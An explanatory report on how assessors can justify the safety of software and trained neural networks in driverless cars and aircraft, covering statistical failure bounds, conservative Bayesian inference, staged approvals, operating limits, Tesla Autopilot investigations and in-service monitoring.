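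It takes much more driving to show that the cars are safer than people. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. After 5 billion miles, there would be only an even chance that the difference was statistically significant. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the death rate were only 5% lower. Claims about less serious events require far less driving. The cars could match the human rate of reported injuries with 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, but this would not show that they cause no more deaths.

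The death rate that driverless cars have to match may also fall before the test ends. Kalra and Paddock noted that the American rate for human drivers had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) objected to Kalra and Paddock's assumption of only 100 cars. They had calculated that such a fleet would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough to measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. Jones calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven one hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years. At that pace, they would drive the 275 million miles in about five months.

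A larger fleet greatly shortens the time needed to drive the required miles, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles, so the public is still exposed to the same unproven system over a shorter period. Driverless cars have by now built up an operating record of their own. But a company with 100,000 cars on the road has usually already released them to the public, and Kalra and Paddock asked what it could demonstrate before release.

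### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/t rule depends on four assumptions, which real systems seldom meet exactly. The first is that the recorded inputs are a random sample from the operational profile. If dangerous situations are rarer in the record than in service, the bound will be too optimistic. This can happen when the runway-finding network moves to airports where a low sun over a wet runway is more common.

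An assessor can allow for a known mismatch between test and service conditions. If every kind of situation occurs in the test at least a tenth as often as in service, the assessor need only multiply the bound on the failure rate by ten. No multiplier can cover a situation that never occurred in the test, or an attacker who searches for inputs that make a general-purpose AI system fail. A test with too many difficult cases gives a cautious bound, but may lead the assessor to reject a system that is good enough.

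**Independent demands.** The rule also assumes that a failure on one demand does not change the chance of failure on the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give several reasons why failures may cluster. A car may drive into conditions that cause a series of mistakes, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more.

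A clean record can be almost worthless as evidence if failures cluster. Suppose a network fails on one video frame in 1,000. If the failures are independent, it has only a 5% chance of processing 3,000 consecutive frames without a failure. If they come in bursts that average 1,000 frames and occur about once per million frames, that chance is 99.6%. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the assessor would almost certainly see no failures.

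Salako and Zhao found that assuming failures are independent is conservative in some cases but not in others. It is conservative if one failure makes another less likely, but when failures are rare, this dependence has little effect on the chance of a failure-free record. Salako and Muhammad (2025) report in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can significantly change what an assessor may claim.

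Salako and Zhao found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. A possible reason is that isolated failures, each followed by a correct answer, are evidence against long bursts of failures. Without any failures, the assessor can't rule out that the system just hasn't had its first burst yet. They also found that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in a system, a growing failure-free record can eventually reduce that confidence. As the record grows, a system with rare independent failures becomes less likely to produce it, while a system with long, widely spaced bursts could still do so easily.

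The bound assumes an unchanging system, so it is too optimistic if the system or its surroundings get worse after the test. This can happen even if nobody changes the software. The Patriot missile system's clock error, for example, grew the longer the system stayed switched on. The risk is greatest when a manufacturer collects hours from many units at once. A thousand Patriot systems running for three hours each would have provided 3,000 hours without revealing a fault that took days to develop.

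If developers successfully repair a fault during the test, the record from before the repair makes the system look worse than it now is. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. The only way they could see to gain high confidence in a repair was to run the program for a long time afterwards without the repair causing a failure.

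**The bound assumes that every failure is noticed.** Missed failures, such as incidents that drivers do not report, make it too optimistic. If people notice only one failure in ten, the bound should be 30/t instead of 3/t. Mistaking correct behaviour for a failure makes the bound too pessimistic.

Sometimes nobody can tell directly whether the system failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can overrule a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, either the braking prevented a crash or there was no danger. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the simulation may be wrong. The record also needs to separate unnecessary interventions from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that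 when the record lists only "failures", even an assessor trying to be cautious may reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

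## Combining design review with an operating record

If an assessor knows only that a system has run for a year without failing, the simplest calculation gives it an even chance of another failure-free year. Usually somebody has also reviewed the design, and conservative Bayesian inference combines the two kinds of evidence. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the review supports, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

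### What a review can give confidence in

Nobody knows how to turn a good development process into a failure rate. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) instead uses the design review to support the belief that the software has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. Developers and reviewers try to remove all such faults, and with simple software they sometimes succeed. Nobody can be certain that they have, but an assessor may be able to defend a probability, such as 90%.

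Fault-free software never fails, so if an assessor is 90% confident that software has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail dangerously in its lifetime. For a system that will face 10,000 demands, an assessor relying on a failure rate would have to show about one failure per 100,000 demands to reach the same figure. Freedom from faults also doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs, so the claim carries over to a new use as long as the range of situations and the correct responses stay the same.

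In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini say they think this explains how aircraft certification already works. On their theory, the extra objectives at the higher levels of DO-178C make certifiers more confident that the software has no dangerous faults. They propose asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that have met a particular group of objectives, and to estimate how many would ever fail because of the faults those objectives address. They also suggest counting the systems in service that have never failed in this way. They acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses.

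A 10% chance of a fault is still serious if faulty software might fail on one flight in 100. The operating record helps because software that unreliable would probably have failed already.

### Assuming the worst about the rest

The method goes back to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), who considered an expert who claims a particular probability of failure and can say how confident he is in the claim. Even slight doubt can greatly raise the average probability of failure. If an expert is 99% sure that software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, there is a 1% chance that it fails at least that often. In the worst case it would then fail on every demand, and the average probability of failure would be about one in 100.

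Suppose an assessor has confidence q that the software has no dangerous fault, and the software then runs for n hours without failing. The assessor wants to know the chance that it will run for another kn hours without failing. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would have survived the first n hours. If its failure rate is constant, its chance of surviving all (k + 1)n hours is x^(k+1).

Fault-free software survives both periods for certain. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of surviving the first n hours is q + (1 − q)x, and the chance of surviving the whole period is q + (1 − q)x^(k+1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of surviving the next kn hours, given the record so far:

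R = (q + (1 − q)x^(k+1)) / (q + (1 − q)x)

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method takes the value that makes R smallest. If x is near 0, a faulty version would almost certainly have failed by now, so the clean record shows that the software is probably fault-free. If x is near 1, even a faulty version will probably survive the next period. R is close to 1 in both cases and lowest somewhere between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the minimum:

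(k + 1)qx^k + k(1 − q)x^(k+1) = q

For q = 0.9 and k = 10, the solution is x ≈ 0.78 and R is about 0.93, so the software has at least about a 93% chance of surviving ten times as long as it has already run. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the figure is 9%. In this worst case, the faulty version fails on average once in about four times the length of the record, so it could have produced the record but would probably fail during the next period.

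The assessor might object that a faulty system could have any of many failure rates, not just one. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that no mixture of rates gives a lower answer than the worst single rate. The same formula gives these worst-case chances for other values:

| Confidence in freedom from faults | Next period as long as the record | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
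| No prior knowledge | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

As the next period gets longer, the chance of surviving it falls towards q but never below q. Without prior knowledge, that chance falls towards zero.

A prior that looks pessimistic can make an assessor far too confident. If the assessor assumes that faulty software fails on every demand, a single success would prove that the software had no fault. The worst-case prior depends on both the record and the question, so the assessor has to work it out again for each new question.

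### A network that makes mistakes

Developers of a trained network usually cannot claim that it has no faults, because they have seen it make errors. If the runway-finding network gets 1% of its test images wrong, and some of those errors could make an aircraft land in the wrong place, then q is zero. The formula reduces to x^k, which can be arbitrarily close to zero in the worst case, so the method guarantees nothing, however long the record is.

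If the developers can show that some errors are harmless, for example because the software that smooths the aircraft's position removes an error that appears in only one frame, they could still claim that the whole system has no dangerous fault. But this is hard to argue for a component with no backup. For classifiers in driverless cars, Salako and Muhammad (2026) go further and assume that the error rate cannot fall below some small positive value. They cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six sets of images, in which even the best made errors.

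The developers can make a weaker claim, that the failure rate is below some small bound. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a network fails no more than once in a million hours, and it has run for 10,000 hours without failing. In the worst case, a network that meets the bound only just meets it. Its chance of surviving the first 10,000 hours is e^(−0.01), or 99%, and its chance of surviving all 110,000 hours is e^(−0.11), or 89.6%. These two numbers replace the certainties in the formula:

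R = (0.9 × 0.896 + 0.1x^11) / (0.9 × 0.990 + 0.1x)

The smallest value of R is 0.84, again at an x of about 0.77. The guarantee for the next 100,000 hours has dropped from 93% to 84%, because even a network that meets the bound has nearly a 10% chance of failing in that time.

The weaker claim loses much more of its value over longer periods. A network that fails once in a million hours will almost certainly fail within ten million, so the guarantee falls towards zero instead of towards q. For a 90% chance of surviving a billion hours, the failure rate would have to be about one in ten billion hours.

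### Growing the fleet in stages

An aircraft maker can start with a small fleet and use that fleet's record to justify a larger one, so it doesn't need to justify a billion hours of operation on the first day. This is called bootstrapping. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the first year of service needs confidence for only about 100,000 flight hours. If a review gives 95% confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, they think 10,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to justify that first year. By the formula above, the worst-case chance of completing the year without a failure is 96%.

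After the first year, the record is 110,000 hours long, which justifies another 1.1 million hours with the same worst-case chance. At that pace, five stages in all would bring the total past 1.6 billion hours. Few manufacturers could expand so fast, and a slower one would have a better chance at each stage because it would add fewer hours relative to those already recorded.

A regulator can also use the procedure in reverse, setting the acceptable risk and calculating how much operation to allow. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this amount the "confidence horizon". Suppose the regulator requires a 95% chance of no accident in the next stage, and the review gives 90% confidence that the system has no faults. That stage can then be about three times as long as the record, so after 10,000 hours the operator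 could run for about another 30,000. This would take ten months with 100 cars each driving an hour a day, but only one month with 1,000 cars, so an operator that buys more cars has to return to the regulator sooner.

This approach may soon stop working for a learned component if its developers can claim only a bound on its failure rate. In the example with 90% confidence in one failure per million hours, the first 100,000 hours had an 84% chance of passing without a failure. For a second stage of 1.1 million hours, the worst-case chance is only 31%. A longer record helps rule out bad networks, but it doesn't make a network that just meets the bound more reliable. To continue, the assessor would need evidence for a stricter bound.

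As with any service record, the stages add up only if the network and its conditions of use stay the same.

### Who carries the early risk?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, has criticised bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. Without any prior confidence, the first users are taking part in an experiment. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts that the method is sound when it starts from justified confidence, but objects that early users carry more risk than later ones.

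The figures for the aircraft example support his point. At 95% confidence, the chance of a failure during the first stage could be as high as 3.6%. That stage covers 100,000 hours, so the rate could be as high as one failure per 2.8 million hours. The second stage has the same upper limit but covers 1.1 million hours, so its rate is at most one per 30 million. The manufacturer and the regulator face the same chance of an accident in each stage, but an hour in one of the first aircraft may be eleven times as dangerous as an hour in one from the next batch.

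Bloomfield and Rushby concede the point but consider the method ethical because the estimated risk is acceptable at every stage. They compare it with the British principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator first shows that the risk is tolerable, then uses experience to lower the estimate.

This reply is reasonable if the starting confidence is right. If the review deserved only 50% confidence instead of 95%, the chance of a failure in the first stage could be as high as 40%, and the assessor's mistake would put early users at risk. Some of the people at risk have also not agreed to it. Passengers can decide whether to get into a new driverless car, but the car could also hit pedestrians who cross in front of it.

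### What one failure does

All these calculations assume a record with no dangerous failures. A single dangerous failure proves that the software has a fault. Since the assessor stated no other belief about the software, the worst case is that it fails almost every time, and the guarantee drops to zero.

Salako and Muhammad gave a general solution in 2025 that also covers records with failures. The assessor has to divide the possible failure rates into at least three ranges and state a probability for each. This lets the assessor express a belief that the software is very reliable but not perfect, and some of that belief remains after a failure. They also showed how much extra operation the worst-case assumption can require. Suppose an assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle the next 46 demands without a failure. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally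 plausible, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor states only three probabilities from that prior, the number can be 46,861. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

The kind of failure also affects how much further evidence an assessor needs. In one example from Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper, a driverless-car monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. To restore 95% confidence in the monitor, an assessor who separates false alarms from missed dangers may need about 10 trillion more correct decisions. An assessor who counts both simply as failures would need about a thousandth as many.

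Confidence may never recover if the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor makes only one kind of mistake. If the worst-case assumption is that a good monitor never misses a danger, one miss proves that this monitor is not good.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults improves a fleet's long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps operating after a fault appears and some repairs are imperfect. Aviation already works this way, with airlines reporting incidents and regulators ordering corrections. But the assessor has to justify the repaired system again.

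### Adapting the method to deep networks

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to build a whole safety case around this method. Developers first use evidence from data collection, training and verification to justify some initial confidence that the network's error rate is low. They then use operating data to increase that confidence, applying conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst case.

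To connect the development work with the failure rate, Zhao and colleagues divide the network's error into three parts. The first is the error that no classifier could avoid, for example because two people would label the same blurred image differently. The second is the gap between the best possible classifier and the best one that the chosen network design could represent. The third is the gap between that network and the one the developers trained. Better design and training can reduce the second and third parts, ideally to zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assessors might therefore have some confidence that both are zero, just as they might believe that a conventional program has no faults.

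This gives the review a clear target but no number. Even if both gaps were zero, the assessor would still need to know the size of the unavoidable error, which could be far above one in a million for images taken in fog or low sun. It is also hard to see what evidence could show that training had found exactly the best network. Zhao and colleagues present the framework as a first version and list open problems, including changes in the operational profile. They also assume that each demand is independent of the last.

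Later work has partly addressed these problems. In the 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad let the assessor state some doubt about whether failures are independent. With even a little doubt, a long enough failure-free record starts to lower the worst-case confidence, as Salako and Zhao had found. In this example, that confidence eventually approaches zero.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, ask how much a car's winter record counts as evidence when the same car, with the same software, drives in summer. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in summer. They calculate that 1,000 winter situations without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. This is more careful than counting all of the winter record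 or none of it. But the 90% is a judgement, and it could be wrong if the network has trouble with something more common in summer, such as children playing near the road.

### What could justify the prior?

Each of these methods requires the assessor to supply a starting number, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the example of a network that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure, an assessor with 90% confidence in the bound gets an 84% chance that the network will survive the next 100,000 hours, while one with 50% confidence gets 54%. The record cannot show which assessor is right, because a network that fails once in 40,000 hours would usually have the same failure-free record.

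Those who think review can supply the number can point to earlier products. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that an organisation could cite similar software it built in the same way, which has since run for years without trouble. The records of those products may show that any remaining faults hardly ever cause failures, even though nobody can prove that there were no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo call this "quasi-fault-freeness". The idea suits networks because it doesn't require perfection. Other industries also use expert judgement where data are scarce. Salako and Muhammad mention US nuclear risk assessments that used formal procedures to turn experts' opinions into probabilities. Such procedures let others inspect the reasoning, though they don't guarantee a single correct number.

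For a network without a backup, however, collecting the evidence from earlier products would take a long time. Showing with 95% confidence that one earlier network fails less than once in a million hours takes three million failure-free hours. If the assessor starts with no opinion about how often the process works, eight earlier networks must all meet that target before the assessor can be 90% confident in the ninth. That would take 24 million hours, and the ninth network would have to be similar enough to the others for their records to count as evidence.

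Without such records, the assessor has to judge how strongly a good review result supports the claim that the network meets the bound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Evidence that is equally likely either way does not support the claim. Suppose the assessor starts at 50% confidence and the review passes 95% of the networks that meet the bound. If it also passes half of those that do not, a pass raises the assessor's confidence to only 66%. To raise it to 90%, the review would have to reject about 89% of the networks that do not meet the bound. Nobody has measured how many of these networks a review like AMLAS passes. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on this kind of judgement.

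Experts are also unlikely to guess the number well. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities accurately when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. But a software assessor sees few products and may never find out how reliable they were. Bishop and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the safety case for a driverless car has to rest mainly on evidence from driving, because machine learning undermines the usual checks on software.

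The argument against relying on design review is stronger than the argument for it when the claimed failure rate is as low as one in a million hours and no similar network has a long operating record. For a looser bound, such as one failure in 1,000 hours, developers can test a review's predictions within months, and the review may deserve substantial weight. They must not count the same tests again as part of the operating record.

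An assessor with little prior confidence can still approve a short period of use. In the 10,000-hour example, with 50% confidence in the bound, the worst-case chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without a failure is 97%. Even with no prior knowledge, the calculation gives 91%.

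## Limits on use

Limits on use cap the harm that a hidden fault can cause before somebody discovers it, and they keep future use similar to the use that produced the evidence. The expected harm over a period of use is roughly

H = λ × t × h

where λ is the failure rate, t is the number of hours that all units run, and h is the average harm per failure. A regulator can limit t by capping the number of units or hours, and h by capping, for example, a car's speed. Limits on the conditions of use help to keep λ close to the rate that the assessor estimated, and an expiry date makes the operator check that estimate again.

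### Where the system may work

A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is approved to operate. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) told the Senate Commerce Committee that area, environmental conditions or the availability of a human occupant may limit a driverless car's domain.

The operator of the runway-finding network can rule out its use in conditions known to be dangerous, such as a low sun over a wet runway, but this removes only the hazards that somebody has identified. Allowing its use only in conditions where it already has a substantial record is safer, because this also excludes unknown hazards that occur only outside those conditions. At a new airport, the network could build up a record by running on each approach without anybody acting on its output.

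Bloomfield and Rushby propose much narrower "micro" domains, each matched to a particular backup, or guard. In traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar with an emergency brake. On a fast road the car has to detect obstacles further ahead, so they suggest cameras with conventional image processing, and a guard that controls the car's speed. A detector would recognise the current micro-domain and switch to the matching guard, which should cause fewer false alarms and gentler interventions than a single guard used on all roads. An operator could also confine the car to micro-domains that have a guard, so that the learned component never worked without a backup.

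### What a failure can do

Suppose a car's network reliably detects pedestrians only within 40 metres. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from v metres per second is v + v²/14 metres. It can stop within 40 metres from just under 40 miles an hour, but from 60 miles an hour it needs about 78 metres. A speed cap can therefore prevent some crashes as well as make the others less severe.

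Carmakers do not always set such caps. Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, let drivers set speeds up to 20 miles an hour above the posted limit and turn off automatic emergency braking, according to Collision Repair Mag. After investigating two crashes, the NTSB (2026) criticised both Ford's implementation and the lack of federal guidelines. Ford replied that nobody had found quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. The NTSB has recommended federal guidelines for partly automated cars that include maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do.

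If a trained network controls a drug pump, the hospital can cap the hourly dose. The network then cannot cause a large overdose, though it can still give too little. Designers can also limit a network's authority by letting it advise a pilot but not steer, which is less dangerous provided the pilot notices its mistakes. Boeing loosened a limit on automated authority when it let MCAS move the 737 MAX's tail surface further in one activation.

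Nobody needs to know what the hidden fault is for these caps to work, and a simple conventional guard can enforce them.

### How much use to allow

Suppose a system has run for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. By the 3/t rule, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails dangerously no more than about once in 100,000 hours. If a permit allows 10,000 more hours in the same conditions, the expected number of dangerous failures at that rate is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 9.5%.

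If those hours pass without a failure, the record grows to 310,000 hours and the bound falls slightly. For the same 0.1 expected failures, the next permit can cover 10,333 hours. In general, after t failure-free hours the next permit can cover t/30 hours, so each permit is about 3.3% longer than the last. The record takes 22 permits to double, and together they allow up to 2.2 expected failures, so a regulator should set a limit on the total as well as on each permit.

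A failure should shorten the next permit. With one failure in 310,000 hours, the 95% bound rises to about one in 65,000 hours, and the next permit falls to about 6,500 hours. The operator would also have to investigate the failure before continuing.

A regulator can expand permits much faster if a design review provides some prior confidence, as in bootstrapping. For deep networks, Zhao and colleagues describe a practice in which the operator accepts the remaining risk when the evidence is insufficient, restricts use to minimise that risk, and relaxes the restrictions as confidence grows. Limiting the harm from each failure can also justify more hours of use. If a lower speed makes each failure a tenth as likely to kill somebody, the regulator can allow ten times as many hours for the same expected number of deaths.

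The regulator should cap the number of units as well as the total hours. A fleet of ten cars would take 1,000 hours to use up a 10,000-hour permit, so the operator would probably have time to stop the other cars after a first failure. A fleet of 10,000 would use it up in an hour, and a fault present in every car could cause many crashes before anyone reacted.

### Approvals that expire

Unlike a metal part, a network does not need a retirement life. But the evidence for the network can go out of date as its surroundings change, such as when road crews paint new markings or hospitals buy new scanners.

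If an approval has an end date, the operator must show that the evidence still holds before using the system past that date. Without an end date, the regulator may have to prove that something has gone wrong, which is difficult when the operator has most of the data. The French nuclear regulator set a time limit when it accepted the top of the Flamanville reactor vessel only for temporary use.

An expiry date alone is a weak limit, because the fleet can grow tenfold before then. A regulator can also cap the fleet's total hours, for example by approving 10,000 hours or six months of use, whichever comes first.

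### Noticing the edge of the domain

Limiting the conditions in which a system may operate helps only if the system, or somebody supervising it, notices when it is outside them. A car can check the type of road with satellite positioning and a map, but it may need a learned component to detect fog, glare or dirt on the lens. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers would have to assure this detector too, but they think its task is fairly simple, so conventional software, or a learned component that deserves some trust, could conceivably do it.

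Out-of-distribution detection is a more general approach, meant to flag any input unlike the training data. The software scores each input, for example by the network's confidence in its answer or by how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. If the score passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

Researchers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. A detector that does well on this test may still be of little use in a car. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. To reduce false alarms to one an hour, the detector could reject only one familiar image in 36,000, and the looser threshold would let more unfamiliar images through. Combining several images reduces scattered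 false alarms but delays the warning. The test result also depends on which unfamiliar images are used, since a picture of a fish is much easier to reject than one of an unusual lorry.

Evidence from road use is discouraging. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that relies only on cameras, has software meant to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reported that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla estimated that a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine crashes. The Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving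 feature* (2026) reported that the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

The nine crashes suggest a common-cause failure. The conditions that impaired the cameras may have disabled both the driving software and the detector that should have warned about those conditions. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The nine crashes do not give a failure rate for the detector, because nobody has counted how often it worked.

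### Autopilot on the wrong roads

A road's type is easier to check than fog, but Tesla did not restrict its older Autopilot system to the roads it was designed for. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed while the driver supervises. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a truck that had turned across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Axios' *Tesla's safeguards 'lacking' in self-driving car crash* (2017) noted that the road was not limited-access, so traffic could cross it.

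Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on such roads, but the software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 miles an hour, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017). Consumer Reports wrote that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes before the crash and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

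NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records the safety board's recommendation that manufacturers build in a safeguard to prevent use in conditions they had not designed the system for. The board also wanted a method of verifying such safeguards. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* describes how Tesla changed the system to warn drivers sooner when their hands were off the wheel, with the timing depending partly on the road. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on when using roads other than highways.

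NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside 489, for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver's fault. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road in low-traction conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
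| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off automated steering | 111 |

Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and make sure they used the system appropriately, and that this left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

Many of the drivers had time to act. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could measure this. Another fatal crash occurred in July 2023, seven years after the one in Florida, when a Tesla on a Virginia highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer.

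These findings do not show that cars using Autopilot crash more often than other cars. Tesla receives automatic data mostly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA therefore relied on how the crashes happened as well as on a comparison of rates.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update, though it disagreed with the regulator's analysis, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The update made some warnings larger and could suspend Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly failed to pay attention. Away from highways, it made the attention checks stricter near traffic controls such as signals but did not block Autopilot.

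NHTSA opened a review of the recall in April 2024, after identifying 20 crashes in updated cars. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists use in unsuitable environments among the problems to review. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that, in preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, engineers found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. With one new feature, accidental steering input also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably. But owners of recalled cars had to turn this feature on themselves, and could turn it off while driving.

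By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled vehicles, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This shows that Tesla delivered the update, but not that the update prevented crashes. The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, because nobody can tell whether crashes became less frequent without knowing the distance driven.

### Will the limits hold?

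Restrictions can reduce a company's sales, so the company has a reason to relax them before the evidence justifies it. In March 2026, as the investigation of FSD in poor visibility became more serious, the Associated Press reported that Tesla planned to start producing a car without a steering wheel or pedals the following month. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had also said owners would soon be able to rent out their existing cars as driverless taxis.

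A regulator can make limits harder to weaken by requiring software to enforce them and having independent testers try to bypass them. It can also state before the first permit how many failure-free hours the operator needs for the next one. An expiry date on each approval also helps, unless renewal is automatic. The courts provide some pressure against weakening limits. A Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, and in February 2026 a judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million, Digital Trends reported. But the jury decided the case six years after the crash, too late for such a verdict to replace a limit on use.

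Another objection is that strict limits make a product useless. Consumer Reports noted that the safety board's proposed limits could slow the development of some features. But when NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems, it called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operation, so other companies were selling driver assistance whose monitoring better matched how freely drivers could use it. The BlueCruise investigation shows that a competitor's safeguards can also be inadequate.

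The objection is stronger for a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people. An airline with 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would use up a 10,000-hour permit in ten days, and even a 9.5% chance of a crash in that time would be unacceptable. If no limit can keep the risk acceptable and still leave the product worth using, the regulator should refuse approval until the developers have better evidence or a backup.

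## Monitoring in service and approving updates

An approval rests on assumptions that may prove wrong, or stop being true, once the system is in service. The operator has to keep checking them and act when one fails. The fix is often to change the software, but changing a trained network can invalidate much of the evidence behind its approval.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, would make approval conditional on engineers re-examining the system at set intervals and after particular events. They would need to do this because sensors deteriorate, conditions change and updates alter behaviour.

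### What to record

A good system has too few accidents for them to reveal much. The operator can also record each override by a pilot or driver, each emergency braking and each monitor alarm, along with random samples of apparently normal operation. The operator should also look for harms other than collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews.

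Each event record must include the software version and the inputs, or investigators may be unable to reproduce the event. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers may have to treat logging itself as a critical function. They cite the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, whose failures were difficult to prove.

Often the network's output can't be checked against a correct answer, but later images can sometimes supply one. If a car first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, software can go back through the stored images and count those in which the pedestrian was visible but the network missed her. Another sensor can also provide a comparison. If radar finds 10,000 pedestrians and the camera network missed 50 of them, the network's estimated miss rate is 0.5%. This estimate is too low if the pedestrians that radar misses are also hard for the camera to see, because pedestrians missed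 by both aren't counted. People can check a random sample of images for these pedestrians, but the sample must be large if such misses are rare.

The operator should keep near misses separate from failures. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. A network that overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement has failed, even if nobody was in danger. If a child runs into the road and the car stops just short, that is a near miss, but the car may have done everything right. Both events deserve investigation, but an assessor estimating the failure rate should count only the first.

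### Measuring an assumption

UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator compares a measured quantity with a threshold, and the result supports or undermines a particular claim in the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a driverless car whose safety case claims that it will not hit pedestrians. One supporting claim is that it stays at least a metre away from them. Suppose the case assumes that a car comes closer than this at most once in every 10,000 times it passes a pedestrian. A fleet that passes 50,000 pedestrians a month should then average at most five breaches a month. If breaches are independent, a fleet that only just meets the assumption has a 0.5% chance of 12 or more in a month, so the operator might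 set the threshold at 12. If the true rate were three times the assumed one, the fleet would have an 82% chance of reaching the threshold in the first month. At twice the assumed rate, the chance would be only 30% in one month, but 89% over six months.

Records of how often each self-driving car breaches its minimum distance from pedestrians can help locate a problem. Many breaches by one car suggest that its sensors are dirty or faulty, while an increase across the fleet suggests a fault in the design or the safety case. But if the car measures the distance with its own perception software, the records will omit any pedestrian it never detects, so the operator also needs an indicator for missed pedestrians.

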